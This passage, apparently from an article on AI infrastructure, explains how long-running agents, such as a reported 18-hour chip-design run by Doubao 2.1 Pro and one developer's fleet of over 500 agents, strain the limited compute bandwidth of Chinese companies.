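Long-running agents add to the load because they can work for hours without a pause. 张 reports that ByteDance described a chip-design task on which Doubao 2.1 Pro ran for almost 18 hours, and a developer who used the model to direct more than 500 agents at once. Chinese companies can evidently run such jobs, but a fleet with less than a quarter of the bandwidth can't run as many of them on equally large models. Each job also takes capacity that could have answered thousands of short questions.
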